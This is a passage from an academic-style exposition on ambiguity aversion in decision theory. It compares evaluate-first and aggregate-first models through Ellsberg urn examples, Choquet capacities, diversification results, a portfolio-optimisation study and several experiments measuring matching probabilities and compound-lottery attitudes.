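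People might believe that an uneven urn is bad for them. In one treatment, 179 subjects also valued two-draw bets on urns with 40 to 60, 60 to 100, and 95 to 100 red balls. The averages were $0.99, $1.32 and $2.08, and 147 subjects put the three bets in the right order. Subjects in this treatment were as averse to the unknown urn as everyone else, so thinking about uneven urns apparently didn't reduce their aversion. But only half of the 179 saw the uneven urns first, which weakens this comparison. A subject could also recognize that an almost entirely red urn is good without recognizing that a 50–50 urn is the worst.

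A second possibility is that people don't treat the two draws as coming from the same urn. In a test of this, 192 subjects valued a bet with one draw from each of two unknown urns, filled independently. They valued it only 1.7 cents below two draws from one unknown urn, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jabarian and Lazarus accept that subjects may still believe the contents change independently between draws, but argue that this belief would not by itself make the known urn better. They are right if the same procedure fills the urn both times. If it puts in an average share m of red, the chance of a match is m² + (1 − m)², which is again at least one half. But a cautious person may consider any pair of compositions possible, such as 90 red balls for the first draw and 10 for the second. The chance of a match is then 18%, so model-wise dominance no longer favours the unknown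 urn.

They found no sign that subjects believed someone changes the urn after seeing the first ball. If subjects had believed this, the order of the draws should have mattered when one ball came from the known urn and the other from the unknown urn, but it didn't. These mixed bets are another form of Raiffa's coin, because the ball from the known urn determines the colour that the other ball has to match. They have exactly a one-half chance of winning under every composition, yet subjects valued them significantly less than bets on two draws from the known urn.

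The third reading is that people avoid complexity. One treatment replaced the unknown urn with one whose contents were decided by a uniform random draw, so nothing was ambiguous, but the odds (a 67% chance that two draws match) took some work to find. In another abstract of the same paper, Jabarian and Lazarus report that aversion to complexity explains about 43% of the variation in the two-draw paradox and about 38% in Ellsberg's original one. This complicates the claim that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake. Someone who never works out that a match has at least an even chance doesn't know that model-wise dominance applies, so they aren't rejecting it. Kuzmics and colleagues (2020) provide some support for this reading. About 48% of their subjects bet on a known 49% chance, although they could have had a 50% chance by tossing a coin to choose a colour in an unknown two-colour urn.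 Such choices became rarer after explanatory videos.

ATE allows a preference for the known urn but gives no reason to expect one. A risk-neutral Choquet bettor who pays 8.5% more for the known urn assigns a match in the unknown urn a chance of 0.46, which the axioms permit but do not favour. The first-order infimum over the compositions is exactly 0.5, which implies indifference, while a bettor who averages over equally likely compositions gets 0.67 and prefers the unknown urn.

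An experiment by Yang and Yao (2017) is a better test of the aggregate-first order. As Jabarian and Lazarus describe it in the 2022 version of their paper, subjects drew two balls, again with replacement, and won 50 yuan if the first was red and another 50 if the second was white. The expected payment is 50 yuan whatever the urn's composition, and the more uneven the urn, the less the payment varies. A risk-averse ETA bettor should therefore favour the unknown urn over a 50–50 one, but Yang and Yao estimated that as many as 45% of risk-averse subjects violated monotonicity.

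Here, a bettor who aggregates by taking the infimum prefers the known urn under every statistic. The chance of winning something is lowest in a 50–50 urn, where it is 3/4, and the chance of winning 100 yuan is lowest in an urn of one colour, where it is zero. The unknown urn's representative distribution therefore gives a 3/4 chance of 50 yuan and nothing otherwise. The known urn gives the same chance of nothing, but also a 1/4 chance of 100 yuan.

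## How do the two orders separate attitude to risk from attitude to ambiguity?

Both orders represent attitude to risk with the statistic γ. ETA represents attitude to ambiguity with the aggregator ρ, while ATE represents it with the mapping from acts to distributions. If the two parts are separate in each order, changing one should not change the effects of the other.

The separation is easiest to check on acts with known odds, because only γ should affect their value. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) proves this for a model that combines weights on the compositions with a general statistic. If every composition gives an act the same distribution, the act's value is the statistic of that distribution, whatever the person's attitude to ambiguity. Choquet ATE guarantees this only for events from the known source, which is why it can give Raiffa's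 bet a lower value.

Comparing two people's attitudes is harder. Laeven and Stadje observe that rival definitions of uncertainty aversion differ mainly in which behaviour they attribute to attitude to risk and which to attitude to ambiguity.

### Why sure payments are a poor yardstick

Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997) show in *Ambiguity Made Precise* that Ben can prefer a sure payment to an ambiguous bet whenever Ann does, even if he is only more risk averse than she is. Suppose both think red and black equally likely in an urn of unknown mix. Ann is risk neutral and Ben has square-root utility, so a $4 bet on black is worth $2 to her and $1 to him. Ben therefore takes any sure payment that Ann would take over the bet, but this reflects his greater dislike of risk, since neither of them reacts to ambiguity.

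Ghirardato and Marinacci therefore apply the test only to people with the same utility function. Under Choquet expected utility, one such person is more ambiguity averse than another exactly when the first person's capacity is no higher than the second's for every event. Under maxmin, the more averse person's set of priors must contain the other's.

Klibanoff and colleagues use the same test for the smooth model, and require equal beliefs μ as well as equal utility u. They prove that A is then more ambiguity averse than B exactly when

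φ_A = h(φ_B), for some increasing, concave function h.

For example, let φ_B(z) = −e^(−z) and φ_A(z) = −e^(−2z). Then φ_A = −(φ_B)² = h(φ_B), where h(t) = −t² is increasing and concave for negative t. These functions gave act B its earlier values of $1.39 and $1.02.

If φ is smooth enough, A's *coefficient of ambiguity aversion*, −φ″/φ′, must be at least as high as B's everywhere. It is 2 for A and 1 for B. The coefficient is measured per unit of utility, so the comparison needs a common u. Doubling all utilities and halving the coefficient describes the same person, but no rescaling turns square-root utility into linear utility.

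Suppose two people both have φ(z) = −e^(−z), but one has linear utility and the other square-root utility. Their matching probabilities for blue are:

| Prize | Linear utility | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 0.329 | 0.324 |
| $1 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| $6 | 0.231 | 0.288 |

The person with square-root utility is warier of the urn when the prize is below $1 and less wary when it is above $1. In *A Ranking over "More Risk Averse Than" Relations*, Hara (2020) offers a way to interpret the coefficients in some cases that the original comparison doesn't cover.

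### Comparing matching probabilities instead

Van Oosten and Wang replace the sure payment with a spinner bet for the same prize. Ben is more ambiguity averse than Ann if he weakly prefers the spinner whenever she does. They prove in Theorem 4 that, for Choquet ATE preferences, this holds exactly when each of Ben's matching probabilities is no higher than Ann's.

If blue has a matching probability of 0.25 for Ann and 0.20 for Ben, every spinner chance that is good enough for her (0.25 or more) is also good enough for him. If Ben's matching probability for some event were higher than Ann's, a spinner set to Ann's would be good enough for her but not for him. The bet and the spinner pay the same prize, so the proof does not depend on γ.

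Now let Ann have square-root utility and Ben be risk neutral:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probability of blue | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Matching probability of yellow | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Matching probability of red or blue | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Matching probability of red or yellow | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Value of B, $6 on blue | $0.38 | $1.20 |
| Value of Y, $5 on yellow | $0.39 | $1.10 |
| Value of R, $4 on red | $0.44 | $1.33 |

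Ann and Ben both accept the known odds. Ben is more ambiguity averse than Ann, yet he would pay about three times as much as she would for either ambiguous act. Unlike Ann, he would choose B over a sure dollar.

The comparison also leaves many pairs of people unranked. If Ben's figure for yellow were 0.30, neither would be more ambiguity averse than the other. Any two people who use ordinary but different probabilities are also unranked, because a lower chance of blue means a higher chance of not-blue.

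The spinner can also be used to detect pessimism about chances in general. Ghirardato and Marinacci discuss a person with linear utility who values a $1 bet on red and a $1 bet on black, from an urn of unknown mix, at 25 cents each. They classify this person as ambiguity averse, but concede that some of the shortfall from 50 cents may come from a distortion of all probabilities. If the person also values a known even chance of $1 at 25 cents, the matching probability is 0.5 and the urn's ambiguity has no effect. If the person values the known bet at 50 cents, ambiguity explains the whole shortfall. Ghirardato and Marinacci prefer a definition that doesn't require a spinner, because many real decisions lack a rich set of events with agreed odds.

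An ETA bettor has matching probabilities too, but these can depend on γ. Suppose ρ is the plain average of certainty equivalents over all 61 compositions. The matching probability of blue is then 0.333 for a risk-neutral bettor and 0.387 for one with square-root utility, although both use the same ρ. If ρ is the minimum instead, the matching probability doesn't depend on γ. In general, though, only ATE keeps matching probabilities independent of γ, even though the ETA formula puts attitude to risk in γ and attitude to ambiguity in ρ.

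### Comparing all acts again needs equal risk attitudes

Theorem 4 compares only bets that share a prize. A stronger comparison, used by the economist Larry Epstein, requires that whenever Ann prefers an act with known odds to another act, Ben does too, and strictly if she does. Van Oosten and Wang's Proposition 9 shows that this requirement holds exactly when Ben is more ambiguity averse than Ann and both have the same certainty equivalents for known risks.

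Ann and Ben fail it even without ambiguity, because she prefers the sure dollar to R and he prefers R. If Ann becomes risk neutral, they pass. Act T, which pays $9 on blue, $4 on red and $1 on yellow, is then worth $4.00 to her and $3.60 to Ben. Her representative distribution for any act dominates his, so with the same γ he never values an act more highly than she does. Van Oosten and Wang also draw the contrast with Epstein in their companion paper.

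### Splitting a stake between known risks

Theorists often treat a liking for diversification as a sign of ambiguity aversion. A person favours diversification if, whenever two acts are equally good, any split of the stake between them is at least as good as either. In every state, an equal split pays half of what one act pays plus half of what the other pays, unlike a coin toss that selects one of the acts.

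The simplest case has known odds. Half a stake on each half of the spinner's dial turns a $1 gamble into a sure 50 cents. Van Oosten and Wang's Theorem 3 establishes that a person favours diversification among known risks exactly when two conditions hold:

- *Strong risk aversion*: an act that second-order dominates another is at least as good.
- *Weak risk diversification*: splitting is at least as good when the two acts never rank a pair of states in opposite ways, so that their payments rise and fall together.

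To see why these are enough, take two equally good acts X and Y.

1. Rearrange Y's payments around the dial so that they rise and fall with X's. Y's distribution stays the same, so the rearranged act is as good as before.
2. By weak risk diversification, a split between X and the rearranged Y is at least as good as X.
3. The split between X and the original Y has the same expected value but is no more spread out, because high payments on one act can now offset low payments on the other. It second-order dominates the split in step 2.
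4. By strong risk aversion, it is therefore at least as good as X.

Strong risk aversion alone isn't enough, as Eddie Dekel showed in 1989. Imagine someone who values each bet by two cautious methods and keeps the higher figure. The first method is the dual theory with g(p) = p². The second takes 60% of the expected value plus 40% of the average payment in the worst tenth of cases. A 0.9 chance of $1 is worth 81 cents by the first method, and an even chance of $2.70 is worth 81 cents by the second. Suppose the second bet wins only when the first does. An equal split then pays $1.85 with chance 0.5 and $0.50 with chance 0.4, which is worth only 74 cents. The split is worth less than either bet because the two bets get their 81 cents from different methods, and neither method values the split that highly.

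This can't happen with rank-dependent utility, because strong risk aversion requires a concave u and a convex g, and a concave u guarantees weak risk diversification.

### Why the preference may not extend to ambiguous acts

In a Choquet ATE model, weak risk diversification extends to ambiguous acts, since the mapping adds them position by position. Only step 3 can fail. Offsetting payments make a distribution less spread out under ordinary probabilities, but not necessarily under a capacity.

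Van Oosten and Wang's counterexample uses an event A that has an underlying chance of one half and is independent of the spinner. With their general function set to a square root, the capacity of any event that combines A with the spinner is

ν = ((p₁⁴ + p₂⁴)/2)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the event's chance if A happens and p₂ its chance if A doesn't. A pure spinner event has p₁ = p₂ = p, so ν = p and the capacity respects the known odds. For A itself, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so ν(A) = 0.5^(1/4) = 0.841. The same holds for not-A.

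Let γ be the dual theory with g(p) = p². The values are:

| | Spinner, known half | Event A |
|---|---|---|
| $1 on one side | 0.5² = $0.25 | 0.841² = $0.707 |
| Half the stake on each side | $0.50 | $0.50 |

This person splits the stake on the spinner but not on A, where splitting would replace a bet worth 70.7 cents to them with a sure 50 cents. They dislike risk equally in both columns, but on A their strong taste for ambiguity outweighs that dislike.

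People who are averse to ambiguity can also refuse to split. Ghirardato and Marinacci give a capacity for the 90-ball urn with 7/24 for blue and for yellow, one half for red or blue and for red or yellow, and the known odds for the other events. It produces Ellsberg's pattern, and equal chances for the three colours are at least as high for every event, so it is ambiguity averse by their definition and by Van Oosten and Wang's. For a risk-neutral bettor, $7 on red and $8 on blue are each worth $2.33. Half of each pays $3.50 on red and $4 on blue, and is worth

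3.50 × 1/2 + 0.50 × 7/24 = $1.90.

The trouble is that red and blue are worth 0.625 separately but only 0.5 together.

### How supermodularity restores it

That last capacity is not supermodular. Van Oosten and Wang call a mapping *concave* if the representative distribution of a split always second-order dominates the position-by-position average of the two acts' representative distributions. Step 3 requires this property, so with a concave mapping, anyone who favours diversification among known risks also favours it among all acts. They prove (Theorem 5) that a Choquet mapping is concave exactly when ν is supermodular.

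One direction is that if the mapping is concave, ν is supermodular. A stake split equally between a $1 bet on event A and a $1 bet on event B pays $1 if both happen and 50 cents if only one does, so its representative distribution has an expected value of ½ν(A ∪ B) + ½ν(A ∩ B). The average of the two bets' separate distributions has an expected value of ½ν(A) + ½ν(B). Concavity implies that the first expected value is at least as large as the second, so ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B), which is the definition of supermodularity.

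For the other direction, second-order dominance compares the average payment in the lowest share of each distribution, for every size of share. When ν is supermodular, this average equals the lowest such average over the core, as in the worst-case form of Theorem 6. Under any single probability assignment, the split's average is at least the mean of the two acts' averages. The inequality still holds after taking the minimum over the core.

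Ann's capacity is supermodular on the colours. If she is risk neutral, a bet that pays $5.60 on blue and a bet that pays $5 on yellow are each worth $1.40 to her, while half of each bet together is worth 2.50 × 2/3 + 0.30 × 0.25 = $1.74.

Weaker kinds of diversification correspond to weaker properties of the capacity. Suppose the mapping has to reward splits among any number of acts, but only when the result is of a given kind:

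| Result of the split | Requirement on ν |
|---|---|
| A sure payment | The core contains at least one assignment (ambiguity aversion) |
| At most two payments | ν is exact |
| Any act | ν is supermodular |

Ghirardato and Marinacci's capacity meets only the first requirement. A stake split equally between red and blue pays the same on both, but every probability measure in the core gives "red or blue" a chance of at least 0.625, while ν gives it only 0.5.

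A supermodular capacity guarantees a taste for diversification on the urn for every statistic that favours diversification among known risks, but a particular statistic may produce that taste without one. For example, g(p) = p² squares Ghirardato and Marinacci's capacity, which makes it supermodular on the three colours, so this bettor favours diversification. For this bettor, $4.90 on red and $6.40 on blue are each worth 54 cents, and half of each is worth 68 cents. The risk-neutral bettor with the same capacity refused this kind of split. A taste for diversification can therefore come from attitude to risk, and does not by itself show ambiguity aversion.

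Quantile averaging separates them even more sharply. For each composition of the urn, consider the average payoff over any given share of the worst outcomes. Splitting the stake between two acts makes this average at least as high as the mean of the two acts' own averages. Averaging over compositions preserves this, so the mapping is concave, but it isn't ambiguity averse. Suppose the urn holds either 20 or 40 blue balls, and let g(p) = p². A $1 bet on blue is worth 12.3 cents and a $1 bet on red 11.1 cents, so the bettor prefers the unknown odds. The bettor would still rather split the stake between blue and yellow, which gives a known two-thirds chance of 50 cents, worth 22.2 cents.

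### Is aggregate-then-evaluate more flexible?

Van Oosten and Wang conclude that act-to-distribution mappings describe ambiguity in a "richer, more flexible" way than ETA does. Such mappings can change a distribution's tails, spread and asymmetry, which is harder to do by combining values. But without restrictions, both frameworks can represent the same well-behaved preferences, so the claim has to be about which models are practical to use.

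A mapping can treat ambiguity about a top payment differently from ambiguity about a low one, whatever γ is. An aggregator can't, because it receives only one number per composition, and different payments can produce the same number. This is why the risk-neutral Choquet bettor could prefer G to F when no risk-neutral ETA bettor could.

In other respects the Choquet model, the only ATE model they develop in detail, is more rigid, because it doesn't let attitude to ambiguity change with the amounts at stake. The risk-neutral smooth bettor with a square-root φ values B 24 cents below its average value because of the ambiguity. If $10 is added to each of B's payments, the discount falls to 3 cents, and the spinner chance that matches blue rises from 0.293 to 0.329. Under Choquet ATE, that chance stays at 0.293 for every statistic, by cumulative dominance. Many people plausibly worry less about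 unknown odds when they are sure of a good outcome anyway.

In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues with a logarithmic φ, the bettor prefers an act that pays $1 on an event with a known 18% chance to one that pays $1 on an event whose chance is either 10% or 30%. If both acts also pay $100 on a separate event with a known 50% chance, the preference reverses.

Giving up condition R3 would allow for such changes, but comparing two people would then mean comparing their representative distributions act by act.

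A capacity also doesn't distinguish how much ambiguity a person perceives from how they react to it. Ann's matching probabilities for the colours could be worst cases over urns with 25% to 38.7% blue balls, and Ben's could be worst cases over urns with 20% to 44.7%. Ben might then be less well informed than Ann but no more cautious. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026), which studies capacities that change with the level of utility, also acknowledges that a change in the capacity may reflect a change in perceived ambiguity, in attitude, or in both.

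The smooth model of Klibanoff and colleagues, which separates μ from φ, does better here because it puts weights on the compositions, not because it evaluates first. Izhakian's ATE formula has the same two ingredients, written μ and Υ, and still leaves γ free.

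## Which order takes less computation and less elicitation?

Van Oosten and Wang suggest that aggregating first is simpler because an ETA bettor has to evaluate both B and Y under each of 61 models, while an ATE bettor only has to choose two numbers, such as 0.25 for blue and 0.28 for yellow. But many aggregators don't need all 61 values, and the comparison omits the work of arriving at the two numbers.

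### How many of the 61 values matter?

With expected utility, an act's value is linear in x, so the lowest value always comes from one of the two extreme urns. A maxmin bettor who considers all 61 compositions therefore needs only two evaluations per act. An α-maxmin bettor uses the same two, and a bettor who takes a plain average needs one evaluation per act, at 30 blue balls.

Other aggregators also have shortcuts. With the quadratic penalty used earlier, the variational bettor can find B's worst composition by solving (30 − x)/360 = 1/15, which gives x = 6. The smooth model uses the whole list, but an integral closely approximates its result. If B's value is spread evenly between $0 and $4, the average of its square root is 4/3, and squaring that gives $1.78 instead of the exact $1.76.

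These shortcuts rely on the value being linear in x. With other statistics, the worst composition can lie between the extremes, and the bettor then has to search for it. This happened with the average of the lowest half of payments on the 12-ball urn.

The ATE bettor also has to determine their two numbers. Picking 0.25 by feel is no easier than an ETA bettor picking $1.50 as the value of B, but 0.25 has the advantage that a Choquet bettor can reuse it for any other prize on blue.

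If the bettor computes the numbers from the compositions, aggregating first can take more work at first. Izhakian's formula averages 61 terms for each event, so the four events with unknown odds take 244 terms. After that, the bettor can value any act on the urn without further averaging. A smooth bettor averages 61 terms for each new act, which also comes to 244 terms after four acts.

### How many numbers must the bettor store?

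A Choquet bettor needs four matching probabilities for the three-colour urn (blue, yellow, red or blue, and red or yellow), but no single act uses all four. An act with k different payments uses at most k − 1 values of the capacity, one for each step above its lowest payment. B uses one and T uses two. Van Oosten and Wang's two numbers are enough for their four acts, but not for every act on the urn.

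The full capacity grows quickly. With n states it has 2ⁿ − 2 entries besides the impossible and certain events, though larger events can't have smaller values. The number of compositions usually grows faster. Suppose the 60 balls that aren't red can have more than two colours:

| Unknown colours | Compositions | Extreme compositions | Events with unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 2 | 4 |
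| 3 | 1,891 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 39,711 | 4 | 28 |
| 10 | about 57 billion | 10 | 2,044 |

With three unknown colours there are 14 non-trivial events, including the two with known odds, but 1,891 possible compositions of the urn. A smooth bettor with unrestricted beliefs would need a weight for every composition. But a maxmin bettor with expected utility who considers every composition only has to check the three in which all 60 balls of unknown colour have the same colour. So the comparison depends more on the aggregator than on the order.

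### Which step can be reused?

An ATE bettor who changes the statistic can keep the same representative distribution. The risk-neutral bettor and the one with square-root utility both used the 0.25 chance of $6. An ETA bettor who changes the statistic has to value the act again under every composition that matters.

Mao and colleagues see being able to reuse one distribution as a main advantage of aggregating first. A risk analyst can build one cautious distribution of losses, apply several risk measures to it, and also use it for simulations that involve no risk measure.

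Evaluating first has the advantage instead when attitude to ambiguity changes. The same risk-neutral values of B, from $0 to $4, were used for all five aggregators compared earlier, but an ATE bettor who becomes more cautious about ambiguity has to build new distributions. Each order can reuse its first step, so aggregating first suits a bank that applies several risk measures to one position, and evaluating first suits a researcher who tries several attitudes to ambiguity.

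Neither kind of reuse helps much when one is searching for an act. An investor choosing a portfolio gets a different act whenever the portfolio weights change, and so needs a new distribution each time.

### Choosing a portfolio

Mao and colleagues therefore rewrote both orders as optimisation problems that standard software can solve. In terms of losses, Expected Shortfall is the average loss in the worst share p of cases. Suppose there are n possible distributions. Both programs look for the portfolio with the smallest bound h, subject to n constraints:

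- Evaluate first: tᵢ + Eᵢ[excess of the loss over tᵢ]/p ≤ h, for every distribution i.
- Aggregate first, with second-order dominance: t + Eᵢ[excess of the loss over t]/p ≤ h, for every distribution i.

The second program needs only one threshold, t. The reduction is larger for complicated risk measures, many of which can be approximated by the highest of several weighted averages of Expected Shortfalls. With three possible distributions, and three weighted averages of ten Expected Shortfalls each, evaluating first requires 180 auxiliary variables and aggregating first requires 60. Both have 90 constraints on shortfalls.

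They timed the two programs on a stocking problem, in which a seller orders goods before knowing the demand. The times were similar for most numbers of products, possible distributions and simulated samples. Aggregating first was noticeably faster when the risk measure had many components. But the shorter program does not always give the same answer as the longer one, as the 12-ball urn showed.

Aggregating first has a clearer advantage when the set of distributions is infinite. Mao and colleagues consider every distribution within a distance ε of a fitted one, where the distance reflects how far losses have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the version of this distance that squares the movements, the second-order robust distribution adds

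ε / (2√(1 − s))

to the fitted loss at position s. That is 0.71ε at the median and 5ε at the 99th percentile. The formula doesn't involve the risk measure, so it works with any probability-weighting function. No such general formula is available for evaluating first unless the weighting satisfies a convexity condition.

They also proved that a set of this kind for 20 stocks together reduces to one of the same kind for the portfolio's total loss, so the solver doesn't have to search over joint distributions of 20 losses.

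Their 20-stock study used daily losses on large American companies, including Microsoft and Walmart, over the same period as their Apple data. Each day after the first 350, they fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the previous 350 days of losses and chose new portfolio weights with a target annual return of 20% and ε = 0.01. Their risk measure was the expected value of the largest of k independent losses. Setting k = 2 gives the dual theory with g(p) = p², while k = 20 describes a much more cautious investor.

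For comparison, they also minimised the same risk measure on past losses with no allowance for error, and minimised variance, as Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952. The results over the remaining 300 or so days were:

| Method | Annual return, k = 2 | Sharpe ratio, k = 2 | Annual return, k = 20 | Sharpe ratio, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past losses only | 25.4% | 1.70 | 26.7% | 1.85 |
| Markowitz | 29.5% | 2.17 | 29.5% | 2.17 |
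| Evaluate first | 32.8% | 2.29 | 30.8% | 2.30 |
| Aggregate first | 33.8% | 2.32 | 32.0% | 2.35 |

The Sharpe ratio is the return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. The two orders also led to similar amounts of trading. With k = 2, the absolute changes in the weights added up to 1.3% of the portfolio per day when evaluating first and 1.1% when aggregating first.

The study doesn't show a computational advantage for either order, because the two problems differ only in the size of the penalty for model error. For k = 2, the penalty's coefficient is 1.15ε if the investor evaluates first and 1.33ε if the investor aggregates first. For k = 20, the coefficients are 3.20ε and 3.99ε. The higher penalty leads the investor to choose more equal weights, which coincided with slightly higher returns in this period.

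### Measuring matching probabilities

An experimenter can measure a Choquet bettor's matching probabilities without knowing the statistic. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, showed how in a household survey. Respondents chose between a box with 50 purple and 50 yellow balls and a box with an unknown mix, with a €15 prize for drawing purple. Anyone who chose the known box was next offered a known box with only 25 purple balls. The known box was adjusted until the respondent was indifferent or had made six choices. Each choice halves the range that contains the matching probability, so six choices narrow it to about 1.6 percentage points.

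Two more questions used a box with ten colours in unknown proportions. Respondents won on one colour in the first and on nine in the second. All three measurements together took about five minutes on average.

Among 666 Dutch respondents, the average matching probabilities were 0.22 for one colour out of ten, 0.40 for one out of two and 0.69 for nine out of ten. A straight line fitted to these averages is about 0.14 + 0.59p, where p is the share of winning colours. It predicts 0.32 for a bet on three colours out of ten. If only the share of winning colours matters, the line's two coefficients replace the 1,022 entries of a general capacity on ten colours. Few respondents switched to another winning colour when they could, which supports treating the colours alike.

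The answers were noisy. When the survey set the known box's chance of winning 20% above the respondent's own matching probability, 19.7% still chose the unknown box. When it set that chance 20% below, 34.1% still chose the known box. A programming error made some of these checks too similar to earlier questions, which accounts for part of the inconsistency. Respondents who played for hypothetical prizes also appeared less averse to ambiguity than those who could win real money. This difference came mostly from respondents with little education, and Dimmock and colleagues based their main results on the respondents who could win real money.

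Colours in an urn are convenient because symmetry suggests how likely each one is. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) extended the method to events without such symmetry. In the first version of the paper (2016), they asked 104 students to bet on whether the Amsterdam stock index would fall by more than 0.2%, rise by more than 0.2%, or do neither. Six matching probabilities, one for each event and one for each pair of events, determine the whole capacity.

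They summarise the six numbers with two indexes. Let s be the average for single events and c the average for pairs. Then

- b = 1 − c − s measures aversion to ambiguity
- a = 1 − 3(c − s) measures insensitivity to likelihood.

For ordinary probabilities, s is 1/3 and c is 2/3 whatever the person believes about the stock index, so b and a are both zero. For someone with s = 0.30 and c = 0.55, b is 0.15 and a is 0.25. Among students who faced no time pressure, the correlation between two rounds was 0.76 for b and 0.77 for a.

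*Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) later generalised the idea to other sets of events for which unknown beliefs cancel out. Its indexes are valid under all popular theories of ambiguity, so experimenters can use them without choosing between ETA and ATE. But two indexes are not enough to value a particular act.

### Measuring sets of priors and second-order beliefs

On the 90-ball urn, maxmin with expected utility requires even fewer measurements than Choquet ATE. Only the lowest and highest numbers of blue balls in the bettor's set matter, and two matching probabilities are enough to find them. A general capacity requires four matching probabilities. For example, if the matching probabilities of blue and yellow are both 20/90, the bettor's set runs from 20 to 40 blue balls.

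This stops working when the set has a more complicated shape. For the urn that is either all yellow or half red and half blue, a maxmin bettor has the same matching probabilities whether the set contains only those two compositions or all 2,601 in the larger set, but values some acts differently in the two cases. To distinguish the sets, an experimenter needs acts with three different payments, which also requires knowing the bettor's utility function.

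Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming a shape. One common choice starts from a single baseline distribution Q and includes every mixture

(1 − ε)Q + εT,

where T can be any distribution. In the α-maxmin version of this model, Baillon and colleagues found that ε = a and b = (2α − 1)ε. The person with a = 0.25 and b = 0.15 therefore has ε = 0.25 and α = 0.8. If Q gives each of the three events a chance of one third, a single event's chance ranges from 0.25 to 0.50, and 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 returns the matching probability of 0.30. The estimate takes no more questions than the capacity did, but it depends on the assumed shape.

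Baillon and colleagues consider both general sets of priors and general capacities too numerous to be practical. They suspect that even three states may be too many for a capacity without further restrictions, so they favour source theory.

Estimating second-order beliefs, the weights on different compositions or models, requires stronger assumptions when nobody can settle bets on which model is right. Baillon and colleagues describe two 2015 studies, one by Brenner and Izhakian and one by Gallant, Jahan-Parvar and Liu, that estimated such beliefs from data. Both assumed normal distributions for the outcomes and the beliefs about them, and expected utility with a fixed form of risk aversion. They fitted the remaining parameters to a single representative investor, so the estimates don't measure differences between individuals.

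Researchers can measure individuals' ambiguity aversion with some evaluate-first models. *Measuring ambiguity attitude* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) derives a measure of ambiguity aversion from Hansen and Sargent's multiplier model and applies it to the American and Dutch populations. That model fixes the form of the penalty, so there is much less to measure than in a general variational model.

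## Which order do people follow?

A choice shows what someone prefers but not how they valued the bets, and many preferences fit both orders. Experiments can still rule out particular models, as the two-draw experiment and the tests of Machina's examples did. A few other experiments come closer to testing the order itself.

### Unknown payments instead of unknown odds

Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *An experiment on outcome uncertainty*, gave 279 students at the University of Alicante lotteries with known odds, but most of the students did not know all the prizes. The possible prizes were €0, €Y, €X and €15, where Y and X were whole numbers from 1 to 14 and Y was smaller than X. One group saw both numbers, and another knew only that a uniform random draw had produced them. A third group knew only their range and order, which made the prizes ambiguous.

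Each student chose one lottery from each of 25 pairs. They also valued each of the 50 lotteries by choosing between it and sure amounts from €0 to €15.

The Ellsberg urn, by contrast, has known payments and unknown odds. The 91 possible pairs of Y and X correspond to the urn's possible compositions, since each pair gives every lottery one distribution. But replacing an unknown payment with its average changes expected utility for anyone who isn't risk neutral, while replacing an unknown chance with its average doesn't.

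Albarrán and colleagues used this to compare two rules. For an even chance of €X or nothing, they are

- "sophisticated": ½ × the average of u(X)
- "naïve": ½ × u(the average of X).

Under the naïve rule, people make a point estimate of the payment and then evaluate the lottery. Under the uniform draw, Y averages €5 and X averages €10. With square-root utility, the lottery is worth €2.42 under the sophisticated rule and €2.50 under the naïve one. A sure payment of €Y is worth €4.47 and €5.00, respectively.

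The naïve rule is a form of ATE. It produces the same distribution as averaging quantiles, because it replaces the payment at each position with its average. The sophisticated rule fits both orders, because the two orders always agree when the bettor averages expected utilities. So even if everyone followed it, this would not show that people evaluate first.

To estimate how common each rule was, Albarrán and colleagues assumed that each choice came from one of the two rules with a fixed probability. The sophisticated rule's estimated share was 52.5% in the full data and 61.5% without the students who often gave inconsistent answers. The 60/40 split in their abstract comes from the second figure. However, the 95% confidence intervals run from −12.5% to 117.5% and from −7.2% to 130.3%, so the data don't rule out any share from 0 to 100%.

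One likely reason is that the rules give similar values. With square-root utility and the true odds, the values differ by at most 53 cents for any lottery on these prizes, while the sure amounts went up in steps of €1.

The students also valued ambiguous lotteries more highly than the others. The average certainty equivalent was about €6.50 when they knew the payments, €7.10 when they knew how the payments had been drawn, and €7.60 when they knew neither. Albarrán and colleagues suggest that the students may have shown no ambiguity aversion because each faced only one of these conditions. In earlier work by Fox and Tversky, ambiguity aversion appeared only when people could compare a clear bet with a vague one.

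### Halevy's four urns

A different kind of evidence comes from how people treat compound lotteries with known odds. In Halevy's experiment, 104 subjects in Vancouver bet on the colour of a ball from each of four urns for a prize of 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and another 38 did so for $20. Each urn held ten balls, which could be red or black:

| Urn | Contents | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
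|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 red, 5 black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown mix | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3 | 0 to 10 red, each number equally likely | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4 | All red or all black, equally likely | $0.95 | $7.74 |

Subjects stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If a randomly drawn offer was higher than that price, they sold the bet for that offer, and otherwise they kept it. Halevy paid out on all four urns.

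Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give a one-half chance of winning, so anyone who reduces compound lotteries should price them equally. Models that evaluate in stages predict differences. For a $2 prize, two of the models described earlier give:

| Model | Urn 1 | Urn 3 | Urn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segal's recursive model, g(p) = p² | $0.50 | $0.34 | $0.50 |
| Smooth model applied to known odds, φ(z) = √z | $1.00 | $0.83 | $0.50 |

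Halevy sorted the subjects by their prices for these three urns. Over both rounds, 58 fitted Segal's pattern best and 58 fitted the pattern of two-stage expected utility, as in the smooth model. The remaining 26 reduced compound lotteries or came within two cents of doing so. No model exactly predicted the rankings of 47 subjects, so Halevy used some judgement in assigning them to the closest model.

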